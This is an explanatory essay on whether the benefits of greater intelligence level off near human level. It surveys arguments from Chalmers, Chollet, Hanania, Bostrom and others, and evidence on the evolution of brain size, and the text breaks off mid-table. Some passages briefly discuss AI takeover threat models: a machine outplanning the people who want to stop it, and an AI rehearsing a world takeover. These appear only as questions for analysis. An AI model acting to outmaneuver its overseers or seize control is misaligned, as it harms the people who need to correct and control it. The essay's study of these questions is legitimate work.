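# Where Diminishing Returns to Intelligence Set In Relative to Human Level

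## What it means for intelligence to stop paying off near human level

Intelligence, in the broad sense common in AI research, is the ability to learn, reason and plan across many kinds of task. In economics, an input has diminishing returns when each extra unit adds less than the one before, as when a farmer spreads more and more fertilizer on one field. Some researchers and essayists think intelligence works the same way and that humans already have most of what is useful, so a machine much abler than the ablest person would get only slightly better results. Their opponents agree that returns must shrink eventually, but expect this to happen far above human level.

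The debate comes from arguments about AI. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's remark into a formal argument that once machines passed the human level of intelligence, machines far beyond it would follow unless something prevented it.

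Hardly anyone thinks that returns to intelligence continue without limit. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study of how AI might develop past the human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) take rapid further progress seriously but still warn that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent. The risk depends much more on where the limit lies than on whether one exists. The usual fear is that a machine could outplan or outmaneuver the people who wanted to stop it, which requires a useful lead over them but not infinite ability. If the limit lies just above the best human experts, no machine can get that lead by thinking better, though it might by being faster or more numerous. If the limit lies far above them, a machine could get that lead before returns flatten out. The political writer Curtis Yarvin, in Gray Mirror's *The diminishing returns of intelligence*, argues that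 there is no AI risk because returns diminish and the smartest people are close to the top of the curve. His conclusion depends on the second premise, which is disputed.

### Three relations under one phrase

"Returns to intelligence" can refer to any of three relations, which an AI system that diagnoses diseases can illustrate. Training the system with ten times as much computing power makes it more capable by some amount. The more capable system diagnoses a larger share of cases correctly. Because of those extra correct diagnoses, some patients recover who would otherwise have died. Each of these steps can have diminishing returns for its own reasons.

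The step from resources to intelligence has the largest literature. A post on the forum LessWrong, *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, estimates a gain of roughly 50 IQ points for each tenfold increase in effective computing power, with a plausible range of 25 to 100. At 50 points, going from IQ 100 to IQ 1000 would take 18 tenfold increases. Research effort is also a resource, including the research AI systems do on their own successors. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats the return on this reinvested thinking as the key issue for Good's idea. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the return is high. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's argument, researchers make the easy discoveries first, and any one component that is hard to improve can hold back the rest. However, Forethought's *Will AI R&D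 Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds evidence that feedback loops could overcome the diminishing returns. Chalmers illustrates the pessimistic case with a 10% gain in intelligence that leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Those gains compound to a total of no more than about 21%.

All of that affects how able machines will become, and how soon. How much that ability would be worth depends on the other two steps, from intelligence to performance on a task and from performance to results in the world. Here, the return to intelligence means the extra performance or results that a given increase in thinking ability brings while the other inputs stay fixed.

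The proviso about other inputs matters most at the last step. A perfect diagnosis saves nobody if no treatment exists. Treatment is a complementary input, something other than thinking without which the thinking yields little. Data, experiments, money, time and other people's consent are often complementary inputs too. Yarvin borrows an example from the physicist Richard Feynman, in which people who have never seen the Emperor of China's nose try to guess its length. A very clever guesser could study the DNA evidence and the portraits of the emperor's relatives and might beat every other guesser, but the emperor's doctor would get a more accurate answer by measuring the nose with calipers.

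### Ceilings, and whose level counts as human

A ceiling is the best result that any reasoner could reach on a task with the information and resources available. Diminishing returns means that each additional unit of ability improves performance less than the one before. The two often occur together, but neither implies the other. If performance grows as the logarithm of ability, returns diminish but there is no ceiling, because each tenfold increase in ability adds the same amount. Performance could also rise in a straight line until it reaches a ceiling, as it would for someone solving equally hard puzzles until none were left.

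A ceiling can be well below perfect performance. Even an ideal forecaster can predict a fair coin flip correctly only half the time, and the remaining error is irreducible because nothing one could know beforehand determines the outcome. In other tasks, perfection is possible in principle, but the final improvements have no value to anyone, so the practical ceiling is somewhat lower. The distance from human performance up to the ceiling is the headroom.

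How much headroom there is above human level depends on which humans one means. A typical adult multiplying two twenty-digit numbers on paper will probably make a mistake, someone trained in calculation will do much better, and anyone with a computer will get it right every time, so the headroom is large, small or nil respectively. Writers on AI choose different comparisons. Chalmers counts a machine as human-level if it matches the average person, as greater than human only if it surpasses the most intelligent person, and as superintelligent if it is at least as far above that person as that person is above a mouse. Genewein and colleagues raise the bar in a different way, by comparing superintelligence with large organizations of people. A well-run firm could still outperform a machine that easily beats every individual at a task.

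### Whether returns "diminish" depends on the measure

An example shows how ambiguous the word is. Suppose a reasoner of ability x solves problems of a certain kind with probability 1/(1+e^−x). The formula gives an S-shaped logistic curve, which is nearly flat at first, rises steeply through 50% and flattens again toward 100%.

The choice of curve has some basis. Psychologists fit logistic curves to single questions on intelligence tests, and according to the LessWrong post, AI systems' scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) follow much the same shape when plotted against the logarithm of computing power. By the post's figures, the chance of answering a typical test question correctly rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points, which would make one unit of x worth about 11 points. A commenter under the post objected that the shape is partly an artifact, because benchmark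 makers don't publish tests that existing systems have already mastered, and they tune the difficulty so that the benchmark will last. This is a fair objection to treating the curve as a law of nature, but the curve is still adequate as an illustration.

| Ability x | Chance of success | Odds of success | Errors per 1,000 tries | Chance of 20 successes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 11.9% | 0.14 to 1 | 881 | practically nil |
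| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 | 500 | about one in a million |
| 3 | 95.3% | 20 to 1 | 47 | 38% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 148 to 1 | 7 | 87% |

Two more units of ability raise the success rate of a reasoner at x = 3 from 95.3% to 99.3%, a gain of four percentage points, while the same increase takes a reasoner at x = −2 from 11.9% to 50%, a gain of 38 points. Measured by success rate, the more able reasoner is well into diminishing returns.

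Measured by odds, returns do not diminish, because each step in ability multiplies the odds of success by e², or about 7.4. The stronger reasoner also gains more when measured by errors. Going from 95.3% to 99.3% success cuts its errors to about a seventh, while going from 12% to 50% cuts the weaker reasoner's errors by less than half. Suppose a job consists of twenty independent problems and fails if any one of them fails. The stronger reasoner's four-point gain then raises its chance of finishing from 38% to 87%, while the weaker reasoner's 38-point gain leaves its chance near zero. Suppose instead that a reasoner can try a single problem twenty times and recognize a right answer. The weaker reasoner then succeeds 92% of the time before any improvement, so extra ability can add little.

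In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that progress can show increasing returns on one scale and diminishing returns on another, and that there is often little agreement about which scale is the natural one. He gives the example of chess ratings, which use the Elo scale. A player's Elo rating is the logarithm of their strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo points, so their strength has grown exponentially. Ord also compares reliability with the average time between failures. As a system's reliability approaches 100%, the average time between failures approaches infinity, so the same progress could seem to be leveling off on a graph of the first measure and exploding on a graph of the second.

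Stretching or compressing the scale used to measure performance doesn't change which of two performances is better, so whether anything beats the best human at a given task is a matter of fact. But whether one performance is near another depends on what the performance is for. A score of 95% may be close enough to 100% for film recommendations but not for the software in a pacemaker.

### Where AI might level off

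Ord expects that AI which improves itself would level off at some point, and lists the ceilings that might stop it:

- The limits of intelligence itself. Even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn things, could lose a game that starts from an unbalanced position, and might find chaotic systems, or systems full of other agents, impossible to predict.
- The limits of intelligence per unit of resource. The solar system has one star, and a mind that needed a galaxy's worth of energy would have a long wait.
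- The limits of a type of hardware. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- The limits of a type of algorithm. The best possible neural network may make poorer use of its computing power than some other design would.
- The limits of training data, which hold little about many skills, especially those that people cannot put into words.
- Earlier limits, which come from some weakness in the system that started the process.

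Only the first item is a ceiling in the sense defined above, a bound on what any reasoner could do with what it has. The other five mostly concern the step from resources to intelligence. The two kinds of limit are easy to confuse. If AI systems stall near human level in some field, people may already be close to the best possible performance there, or the systems may have learned from human examples and had nothing better to learn from. Ord notes that much recent progress has relied on training with answers that can be checked automatically, and that performance may plateau where no such check exists. That kind of plateau would not be evidence about how much a better mind could achieve.

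### The case for a limit close by

The most discussed recent statement of this view comes from François Chollet, an AI researcher who specializes in measuring what AI systems can do. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet called for a definition of intelligence that would allow comparisons between machines and with people. As Ord explains it, Chollet defines intelligence as capability per unit of input, where the input may be training data, computing power or built-in knowledge. In a series of posts in March 2026, quoted by the economics writer Noah Smith on Noahpinion, Chollet concluded from this that intelligence is a "conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". Chollet compared raising it to making a ball rounder rather than building a tower taller, since past some point the ball is so nearly round that further polishing hardly matters. Chollet grants that smart individuals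 are not quite at the bound and that machines will have greater speed and better memory, but says people can get most of these advantages from external tools.

An electric motor that turns 95% of its electricity into motion can become only about a twentieth more efficient. That limits efficiency but not power, since one can always build a bigger motor. Similarly, a learner no more efficient than a person could end up far more capable if it had a thousand times the experience to learn from. Chollet's argument therefore depends heavily on the remark about tools.

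In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Alex Towell disputes the claim that outside aids make up for a narrow working memory. A notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner can think about only a handful at a time and will miss a pattern that exists only in all 500 together. Towell also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every possible problem, and concludes that human thinking is close to optimal only for the kinds of problem our ancestors faced. The theorem is weak support for this conclusion because it averages over all conceivable problems, including endless numbers with no pattern to learn. The notebook argument seems stronger to me because we can check, one field at a time, whether teams and software make up for a narrow working memory.

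Smith makes a narrower claim than Chollet, that people may be close to the theoretical maximum in a few things they do especially well, such as drawing patterns from sparse data, forming judgments and putting them into words. Smith writes that the mathematician Terence Tao sounds superhuman on mathematics but like a fairly smart ordinary person on where to have lunch. Perhaps nobody could be much better at choosing where to eat. The example proves little, since Tao has presumably not spent decades studying restaurants, and a good recommendation depends on having information about the other person's tastes. Smith's more general argument is stronger. Data contain a finite amount of information, and in chaotic systems a tiny measurement error grows until it makes the forecast useless. Smith quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who apply a similar idea to political forecasting.

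Smith presents all this as a possibility and does not think it would make AI unimportant. In the full essay, which Asia Times reprinted, he argues that machines could still transform the economy because people can copy them at will and they can handle huge amounts of data at once. Smith also gives a reason Chollet may be wrong. Some regularities in nature and society may be too diffuse for any person to grasp or explain to a colleague, but orderly enough for a machine to exploit. Smith calls these "cloud laws" and gives human language as the first example.

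Richard Hanania argues in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?* (February 2023) that extra intelligence can fail to help because a problem is too easy or because it is too hard. Once a person understands that 5 × 5 = 25, being smarter adds nothing. Hanania's example of a problem that is too hard is how the United States could bring democracy to China. Someone with an IQ of 120 will give a more sensible answer than someone with an IQ of 80, but Hanania doubts that an IQ of 160 improves on 120. Hanania suspects that most problems are either too easy or too hard in this way, and that people overrate intelligence because they focus on the narrow band of tasks that some humans can do and others cannot.

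Hanania attributes the hard cases to complexity. Three guests at a party form three pairs, six guests form fifteen, and a country contains systems within systems. A chess program can practice against itself because the simulated game is the real game, but an AI rehearsing a world takeover would need an accurate model of the world, which it could test only by acting in the world. Hanania says he has low confidence in all of this and calls himself a novice on AI. *Richard Hanania on AGI risk*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, largely agreed and called the point Hayekian, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is spread among millions of people and no planner can collect it.

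The part about hard problems has a gap, because the logistic curve is flat at both ends. If a person with an IQ of 120 is at x = −10 on some problem, the rough conversion above puts a person with an IQ of 160 near −6.5. Their chances of success are about 0.005% and 0.15%, so an observer would say that both fail and that the extra 40 points made no difference. Yet ten units above the second person, the success rate is 97%. Multiplication would look just as hopeless to an observer who had only compared apes with one another. Flat returns across the human range therefore fit a low ceiling and a distant one equally well, and concluding that the ceiling is low requires a separate reason, such as chaos or missing information. Hanania attempts to give one in his remarks on complexity, though how far it applies will differ between an election and a protein.

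### The case for a limit far above

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, holds nearly the opposite of Chollet's view. In a 2014 public question-and-answer session, *Science AMA series*, he called humans probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", arguing that we filled the niche because we got there first. He also wrote for Edge that human brain power is arguably the main limit on the pace of civilization and, unlike the speed of light, can be changed. The Edge claim is about results in the world, and it would be false if experiments, money or consent usually set the pace.

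Yudkowsky has argued for the same side for many years, including directly with Chollet. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), he answered an essay in which Chollet had called such an explosion impossible. Yudkowsky assessed only whether Chollet's arguments were valid and did not try to make the full case for an explosion. The LessWrong post on computing power describes the picture Yudkowsky and Bostrom share as an express train speeding through a rural station, where the station is the range of human IQ.

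Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics may well limit intelligence, but sees little reason to think that human cognition is close to those limits, and says it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach an upper bound just recently. Chalmers treats diminishing returns as a separate objection, perhaps the most serious of its kind, and admits that the argument for an intelligence explosion fails on some measures of intelligence, such as a logarithmic one. But Chalmers argues that the measure has to match what people ordinarily mean by intelligence, and that on such a measure small differences seem to have large effects. Chalmers's example is that Alan Turing could design a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance.

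The point about evolution is persuasive about how good minds can get, but it doesn't address how much a better mind could accomplish, which is the subject of Hanania's examples. Both could be right. People are presumably nowhere near the best possible minds, but even a much better mind couldn't play noughts and crosses better than a careful adult, who can already play it perfectly. The Turing example is more relevant to Hanania because it addresses what ability is worth, but it is a single, hand-picked case. Konrad Zuse was building programmable computers in Berlin at about the same time, so without Turing, computers would probably still have arrived before long.

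## The human brain and the limits evolution worked under

Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had reached an upper bound on intelligence only recently. Other people look at the same history and conclude that it probably did. Their argument goes like this:

1. Intelligence was so useful to our ancestors that it made humans the dominant animal.
2. Natural selection keeps strengthening a useful trait until strengthening it further brings nothing.
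3. Human brains stopped growing.
4. Extra intelligence therefore stops bringing much at about the level people have now.

The claim about selection leaves out the drawbacks of a larger brain, which uses food and time and brings risks that an animal could otherwise have taken on to raise offspring. Evolution stops enlarging brains at the size where a little more brain would reduce reproduction as much as it helped, and better thinking may still be quite valuable at that point.

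### Where selection stops

Suppose a brain of size x brings a reproductive benefit of 10 ln(x) and a reproductive burden of cx, where c is the burden per unit of brain. Returns diminish from the start, because one more unit adds a benefit of about 10/x, which shrinks as the brain grows. The net benefit, 10 ln(x) − cx, peaks where 10/x, the extra benefit, equals c, the extra burden, so the best size is x = 10/c. That size is 10 when c = 1 and 100 when c = 0.1. A tenfold fall in c therefore makes the best size ten times larger and doubles the benefit, 10 ln(x), from about 23 to about 46, although a brain of any given size is as useful as before.

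Suppose instead that the benefit follows the same curve up to x = 12 and then goes flat, because there is nothing left worth working out. With a penalty of 1 per unit of size, the best size is still 10. A biologist who could study only animals under this penalty would find brains of size 10 in both worlds and couldn't tell which world it was. The difference would appear only if the penalty fell, because brains would then grow to 100 in the first world and to 12 in the second.

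The formula also includes only the benefits that reach the thinker's own descendants. A hunter who works out a better trap feeds the whole camp, but only the hunter bears the burden of the larger brain, so selection can stop increasing brain size well before it reaches what would be best for the group.

Biologists have begun to use measured energy requirements in models of this kind. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, simulated the evolution of hominins, which are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees. Each simulated female divides her energy between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Maintaining a kilogram of brain takes 313 megajoules a year, compared with 30 for a kilogram of ordinary tissue, and the brain stores skills for getting food. Learning has diminishing returns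 in every version of the model. When returns diminish strongly and individuals get much of their food cooperatively, brains evolve to the size of those of *Australopithecus*, only slightly larger than a chimpanzee's. When returns diminish weakly and individuals mostly face the environment alone, brains evolve to modern human size.

Cooperation favors smaller brains in this model because individuals can rely on a partner's skills and save energy. Contests in which rivals try to outsmart one another start arms races in brain size, but brains need too much energy for these races to settle at human size. Selection in the model acts directly on the number of mature ovarian follicles, which determines fertility, and not on brain size. Larger brains evolve because the genotypes that produce more follicles late in development also produce larger brains. If real brains evolved this way, the size at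 which they stopped growing is poor evidence of where more intelligence stops being useful.

That result partly follows from a simplification, since everyone in the model has the same chance of survival regardless of their brain. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, compared the simulated histories with fossils. The final brain sizes match well, but this is weak support for the model because researchers chose three of its parameters to produce the match. The paths to those sizes match less well. Simulated Neanderthals reach their full brain size far too early, and the brain of *Homo habilis* swings between 400 and almost 1,000 grams before settling. The model shows that a cost-benefit account can produce human-sized brains, but not that they evolved this way.

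### What a larger brain costs, and whether machines pay it

Energy is the best-documented constraint. According to the review *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, most mammals spend 3–4% of their resting energy on the brain, monkeys and apes about 8%, and adult humans 20–25%. The share is about 44% in a five-year-old and 87% in a newborn. According to *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*, the brain also cannot cut its energy use during a famine, so an animal has to be able to feed its brain even in the worst season. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* reports that the brain's total energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons, so energy use per neuron is constant, much like c in the formula above.

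A machine also needs energy, but it doesn't have to get it from food or divert it from a growing body. The human brain runs on about 15 watts. A single high-end AI chip can draw about a kilowatt, and a 100-megawatt data center uses as much power as nearly seven million brains. Evolution couldn't have produced a brain that used that much power, but a company can run a data center that does if the results are worth the electricity bill.

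Birth is a more disputed constraint. In 1960 the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn proposed that walking upright favors a compact pelvis while a large-brained baby needs a wide one, a conflict now known as the obstetrical dilemma. On this account, human babies are born early and helpless so that much of the brain's growth can happen outside the womb. Critics reply that a wider pelvis doesn't seem to make walking less efficient, and that pregnancy may end when the mother can no longer supply enough energy, whatever the size of her pelvis. *There is an obstetrical dilemma* (Grunstra, Betti and colleagues, 2023) defends the hypothesis.

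Two studies from 2026 suggest that the pelvis matters, though perhaps not for the reason Washburn gave. In *Insights into Neanderthal development, childbirth, and locomotion*, Zollikofer, Ponce de León and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the pelvis of a Neanderthal woman from Spain and compared it with other Neanderthal remains and 112 modern adults. The two species were very similar in the parts of the pelvis that matter for childbirth but differed in those that matter for walking. Modern women also have wider birth canals than modern men, though their hip joints are no farther apart. Zollikofer and colleagues conclude that the main conflict is between a canal large enough for the baby's head and a pelvic floor strong enough to support the organs above it. They had only two adult female Neanderthals, but their comparison of modern women and men uses a much larger sample.

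Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique*, remeasured the fit between newborn heads and mothers' pelves across the primates. Humans have the tightest fit of any living ape, but several other primates have a tighter one, and in squirrel monkeys the head is larger than the bony opening. Such births can be dangerous, and in one captive squirrel monkey colony 16% of infants were stillborn. The species still survives, so a tight fit looks like a severe disadvantage rather than an absolute limit. Machines don't face this constraint, and they also avoid much of the burden of a long childhood, because engineers can train a model once and copy it, while each human brain has to be grown and taught separately.

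Signals inside the brain are slow. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, reports that even the fastest nerve fibers take 1 to 5 milliseconds to carry a signal across the cortex, the outer layer that does much of the brain's thinking. The energy supply limits the average firing rate across all fibers to 7 pulses per second, give or take 2. Processors run through billions of cycles per second, and light in an optical fiber travels about two million times as fast as a pulse in a fast nerve. Machines don't have the brain's particular speed limit, but these ratios exaggerate their advantage, since a neuron combines thousands of inputs before it fires and billions of neurons work at once.

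Wiring takes up space as well. If every unit in a network connects to every other, 10 units need 90 connections and 100 units need 9,900. Brains avoid most of this by connecting mainly to near neighbors, but long fibers still take a growing share of the volume. White matter, which consists of these fibers, makes up 9% of a pygmy marmoset's brain and about 35% of a human's. Thicker fibers carry signals faster but leave less room for neurons. Hofman extrapolates these trends to larger brains of the same design:

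| Brain volume | What happens at that size |
|---|---|
| About 1,400 cm³ | The modern human brain |
| 2,800 cm³ | The openings through which fibers enter the folds of the cortex reach their greatest total area |
| 3,000 cm³ | White matter fills about half the brain |
| 3,500 cm³ | Processing capacity peaks, and further growth makes the brain less efficient |
| 8,750 cm³ | The cortex and its wiring leave no room for anything else |

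Heat imposes a much looser limit, because blood carries it away. The review *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* estimates that the cortex's wiring would have to be about ten times thinner before it reached the 43–44°C that damages neurons. Hofman cites a calculation that neither heat nor energy supply would physically limit the brain until it was at least ten times its present size. The heart could pump enough blood to a much larger brain, but our ancestors would still have had to find the food to fuel it. Heat is a bigger problem for machines, which pack far more power into a small space, but their builders can add cooling and spread the equipment over a warehouse.

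Harmful mutations impose a different sort of limit by keeping brains below the best their design allows. Each child is born with several dozen new mutations. Most have no effect, but the rest are more likely to harm than help, and selection removes mildly harmful ones slowly. One that reduces its carriers' reproduction by 1% survives for about 100 generations on average, or some 2,500 years, so every population always carries some. How much they contribute to differences in ability between people is a separate question. Software does not accumulate errors this way, because computers can check each copy against the original, although any flaw introduced in training will be in every copy.

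### The limits machines have instead

Machines have their own constraints, including power. More computing uses more electricity, and power stations and grid connections take years to build. The brain does a remarkable amount with 15 watts.

Moving data is a less familiar limit. A brain stores what it has learned in the connections that do the computing, while most computers keep memory and processing apart. Fetching a number from a separate memory chip can take more than a hundred times as much energy as multiplying it. Large AI systems run across many processors, which spend part of their time waiting for one another's results. The brain has a similar wiring problem, but engineers can redesign the layout, whereas every intermediate version of the brain had to survive as it evolved.

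Training data may be the most difficult limit. A child learns to talk after hearing tens of millions of words, while large language models train on trillions. The supply of human writing is limited, and other sources of data, such as experiments and simulations, are more available in some fields than in others.

Any of these limits could stop a particular generation of machines. Power and data movement are unrelated to how capable people are, so there is no obvious reason they would stop machines at human level. Training data could stop them there, because so much of it comes from people.

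### When engineers can do better than evolution

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) developed a more systematic reply to the idea that evolution must already have found the best design. They argue that proposals to improve healthy people with drugs or other treatments face an "evolutionary optimality challenge": if the change would be an improvement, why haven't we already evolved that way? In their view, anyone who cannot answer should suspect a hidden drawback. They describe three kinds of good answer, all relevant to intelligence.

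Human brain size is a compromise that evolved among foragers, for whom food was often scarce and a difficult birth could kill. Many people now have plenty of food and access to caesarean sections, so that compromise may no longer be the best one. The demands on the brain have changed too. Foragers seldom needed to count beyond five or ten, while many modern jobs require statistics or programming. The trade-offs change much more for a machine, because neither food supply nor the danger of childbirth limits its size.

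Human goals may also differ from reproductive success. Bostrom and Sandberg compare this with a mediocre technician who could never design a BMW but could turn one into a crude rain collector. People value contraception, for example, because it prevents reproduction, the purpose for which selection shaped the reproductive system. Greater mathematical ability might have reduced a forager's number of children and still be well worth having. Bostrom and Sandberg add that one should be able to say how the change would have harmed reproduction, because otherwise the harm could be something people care about, such as an illness.

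Some designs were out of evolution's reach. Living cells build with proteins in water, so they were very unlikely to produce a high-performance silicon chip, however useful one might have been. Evolution also gets stuck when a large change would help but every small step towards it does harm. This may be why we still have an appendix. Losing it would probably help, but a smaller appendix becomes inflamed more easily, so selection works against shrinking it gradually. Even a helpful mutation takes time to spread. By Bostrom and Sandberg's figures, one that raises reproduction by 0.1% takes 9,200 generations to go from 0.01% of a population to half of it. That is about 230,000 years, or most of the time our species has existed.

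Bostrom and Sandberg warn against relying too heavily on this kind of answer, because if evolution could have reached the same effect by other means, one still has to explain why it didn't. Evolution couldn't make chips, but it could have made brains with more neurons, so the drawbacks of extra neurons, rather than the absence of silicon, have to explain why human brains are no larger.

### What survives of the argument

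The cost-benefit account suggests a limit on how much a larger brain would have helped foragers. If the brain uses 20% of an adult's energy, a brain one tenth larger would use about another 2%. If selection had really settled at the present size, the extra thinking from that larger brain would have helped a forager's reproduction no more than the combined burden of needing 2% more food, a somewhat riskier birth and more food for each child would have harmed it. That is a modest return for people who lived in small bands with simple tools. We can infer little from it about the value of extra ability to someone designing a vaccine, because foragers had no way to turn that sort of ability into surviving children.

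Evidence also suggests that the brain is well designed, given its materials. *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter* explains the separation of local circuits from long-distance wiring as a layout that keeps signal delays short. Hofman argues that human evolution has nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence. He cites a model by Peter Cochrane and colleagues in which the human brain processes 20–30% less information than the best possible brain of its type, which would be about twice as large. Faster fibers would need more room, and more neurons would need longer fibers, so improving one part worsens another.

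Taken at face value, that estimate leaves room for a 25% to 43% gain in processing. Hofman's own extrapolation puts modern humans at about two-thirds of the maximum, which leaves room for 50%. Whether these gains would matter is unclear, because nobody knows how much better a person would reason with 50% more processing power. Brain size is only a rough guide to cognitive ability. Bostrom and Sandberg give the correlation between the two among people as about 0.33, so brain size accounts for roughly a ninth of the variation. More importantly, Hofman assumes a brain made of neurons and organized as it is now. His limits support the view that biology has little left to gain easily, but they don't apply to a machine with different materials and a different layout.

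Human brains kept growing until very recently by evolutionary standards, but studies disagree on whether they grew gradually or in bursts separated by long pauses. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, found two long periods of little change, each followed by a period of growth. The second lasted from 1.5 million to 700,000 years ago, and growth then resumed until about 10,000 years ago. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, found instead that brains grew gradually within species, and faster in the later ones. They used 285 fossil skulls and allowed for differences in body size and uncertainty about the family tree.

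The earlier pause in brain growth is a reason not to read too much into a plateau. Brains barely grew between about 1.5 million and 1 million years ago, but later grew by about half. An observer at the end of that period could have concluded that the benefits of more thinking stopped outweighing the drawbacks at around 1,000 cm³, a common brain size for *Homo erectus* in Asia. Either conditions changed so that a larger brain became worth its drawbacks, or selection led to a larger brain with fewer of them.

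*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* puts the peak in average brain size at 1,499 milliliters, late in the last ice age. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* reports that the average fell by about a tenth over the past 10,000 years. This decline is the best fossil evidence that brains had reached, or passed, the largest size whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. But it is weak evidence about the value of thinking, because nobody has settled why brains shrank. People may have needed less brain because they could rely more on one another, as in González-Forero's simulations, or brains may have come to fit the same ability into a smaller volume. Over the same 10,000 years, people took up farming, invented writing and built computers, mostly by adding to what earlier generations had learned.

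## From apes to humans: whether we are the least able species that could build a civilization

Farming, cities, writing and science all appeared in the last 12,000 years or so, after millions of years in which our ancestors' brains had mostly been growing. Some writers conclude from this timing that people are near the bottom of the range of minds that could build a civilization. Their threshold argument has four steps:

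1. Ability rose slowly in our lineage, over millions of years.
2. Civilization began soon after ability reached some minimum, where "soon" means soon by evolutionary standards.
3. Too little time has passed since then for ability to rise much further.
4. People are therefore close to the minimum for civilization, and not close to any maximum.

The blog Technically Exists (2018) compares 12,000 years of civilization with 5 million years of rising primate intelligence, a period more than 400 times as long. If a less able species could have built cities, it would have done so earlier, and its members would be asking this question instead of us. For much the same reason, the first vertebrates to walk on land were presumably bad at walking.

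In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that our fate could come to depend on machines, just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. He also writes that humans are probably the stupidest possible species that could start a technological civilization, and that there is no reason to think *Homo sapiens* has reached the peak of what a biological mind can do.

### Whether civilization began as soon as it could

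| Development | Approximate date |
|---|---|
| Our lineage splits from that of chimpanzees | 6–7 million years ago |
| First stone tools | 3 million years ago |
| Oldest fossils usually assigned to *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 years ago |
| Shell beads | 140,000 years ago |
| Braincase reaches its modern rounded shape | 100,000 to 35,000 years ago |
| Oldest known paintings of animals | At least 51,000 years ago |
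| Farming | 12,000 years ago |
| Cities and writing | 5,500 to 5,000 years ago |

These dates fit the first step but are hard to reconcile with the second. Our species existed for nearly 290,000 years without farming, and for the last 130,000 of those some of its members made ornaments, which suggests they had minds much like ours. If they were able to farm, civilization didn't begin as soon as people had the ability to build it.

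The origins of farming support the same conclusion. People began farming independently in ten or so regions, including the Fertile Crescent of the Middle East, China, New Guinea and Mexico, all within several thousand years. Rising seas had by then cut the Americas off from Asia. These populations are unlikely to have all evolved the same missing ability at nearly the same time, but they all lived through the end of the last ice age, which brought a warmer and steadier climate.

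*How minimal is our intelligence?*, a forum post, uses the Fertile Crescent as an example of how farming could develop without people becoming cleverer. Three continents meet there, so farmers had an unusual variety of wild grasses to choose from, and the long dry season favored grains that keep for years. Storage improved gradually, from crude pits around 9500 BC to buildings with raised floors that could keep 80 tons of wheat in good condition for four years.

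The climate was also warm between about 130,000 and 115,000 years ago, but nobody farmed then. The post's explanation is that a gene that arose about 80,000 years ago let people make a fatty acid essential for brain growth instead of getting it from fish, so they could leave the lakes and rivers of central Africa for the Fertile Crescent. Fossils from the caves of Skhul and Qafzeh, in what is now Israel, count against this, because they show *Homo sapiens* living there around 100,000 years ago, before the gene arose. People in the earlier warm period may still have failed to farm because they were slightly less able, or because their populations were too small and scattered to develop and keep the necessary skills.

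If people could have farmed 100,000 years before they did but had to wait for a better climate, the delay would have left them only slightly above the minimum, at least in brain size. Brains grew from about 400 cm³ to 1,350 cm³ over some 6.5 million years, an average of 15 cm³ per 100,000 years, or about 1% of a modern brain. Over the last 700,000 years the pace was nearer 70 cm³ per 100,000 years, or 5%. Size may not be the right measure, since the braincase was still changing shape during this period and the brain's organization may have changed with it. But the argument doesn't need its second step to be exactly right.

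The third step looks fairly safe. By Yudkowsky's figures, even a mutation that raises reproduction by 3% takes 875 generations, or roughly 22,000 years, to spread through a population of 500,000, and farming has existed for only about 12,000 years. He also mentions a claim that human genetic change has sped up a hundredfold since farming began, which, taken literally, would mean 1.2 million years' worth of change in that time. But much of that change probably affected traits like the ability to digest milk and wheat, or skin color at different latitudes.

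The fourth step doesn't follow from the earlier ones, because a species can be close to both the minimum ability needed for civilization and the maximum possible, if the two are close together. We can't tell from the dates how far apart they are, so defenders of the argument usually point to the difference a modest change in the brain made between apes and people.

### What two species can show about returns

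A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly three times as many as a chimpanzee's 28 billion, and the general layout is much the same. Human technology has advanced far beyond the stones chimpanzees use to crack nuts, and has taken people to the Moon. This comparison alone doesn't show that tripling the neurons again would bring a similar gain.

Two points fit any number of curves, however, and one of these points won't stay still. Suppose a species' success grows as some power k of its number of neurons, and take population as a crude measure of success. There were perhaps a million chimpanzees before people destroyed much of their habitat. The value of k then depends on when one counts the humans:

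| Date | Humans | Humans per chimpanzee | Implied k | Predicted gain from doubling the neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 years ago | 4 million | 4 | 1.2 | 2.4 times |
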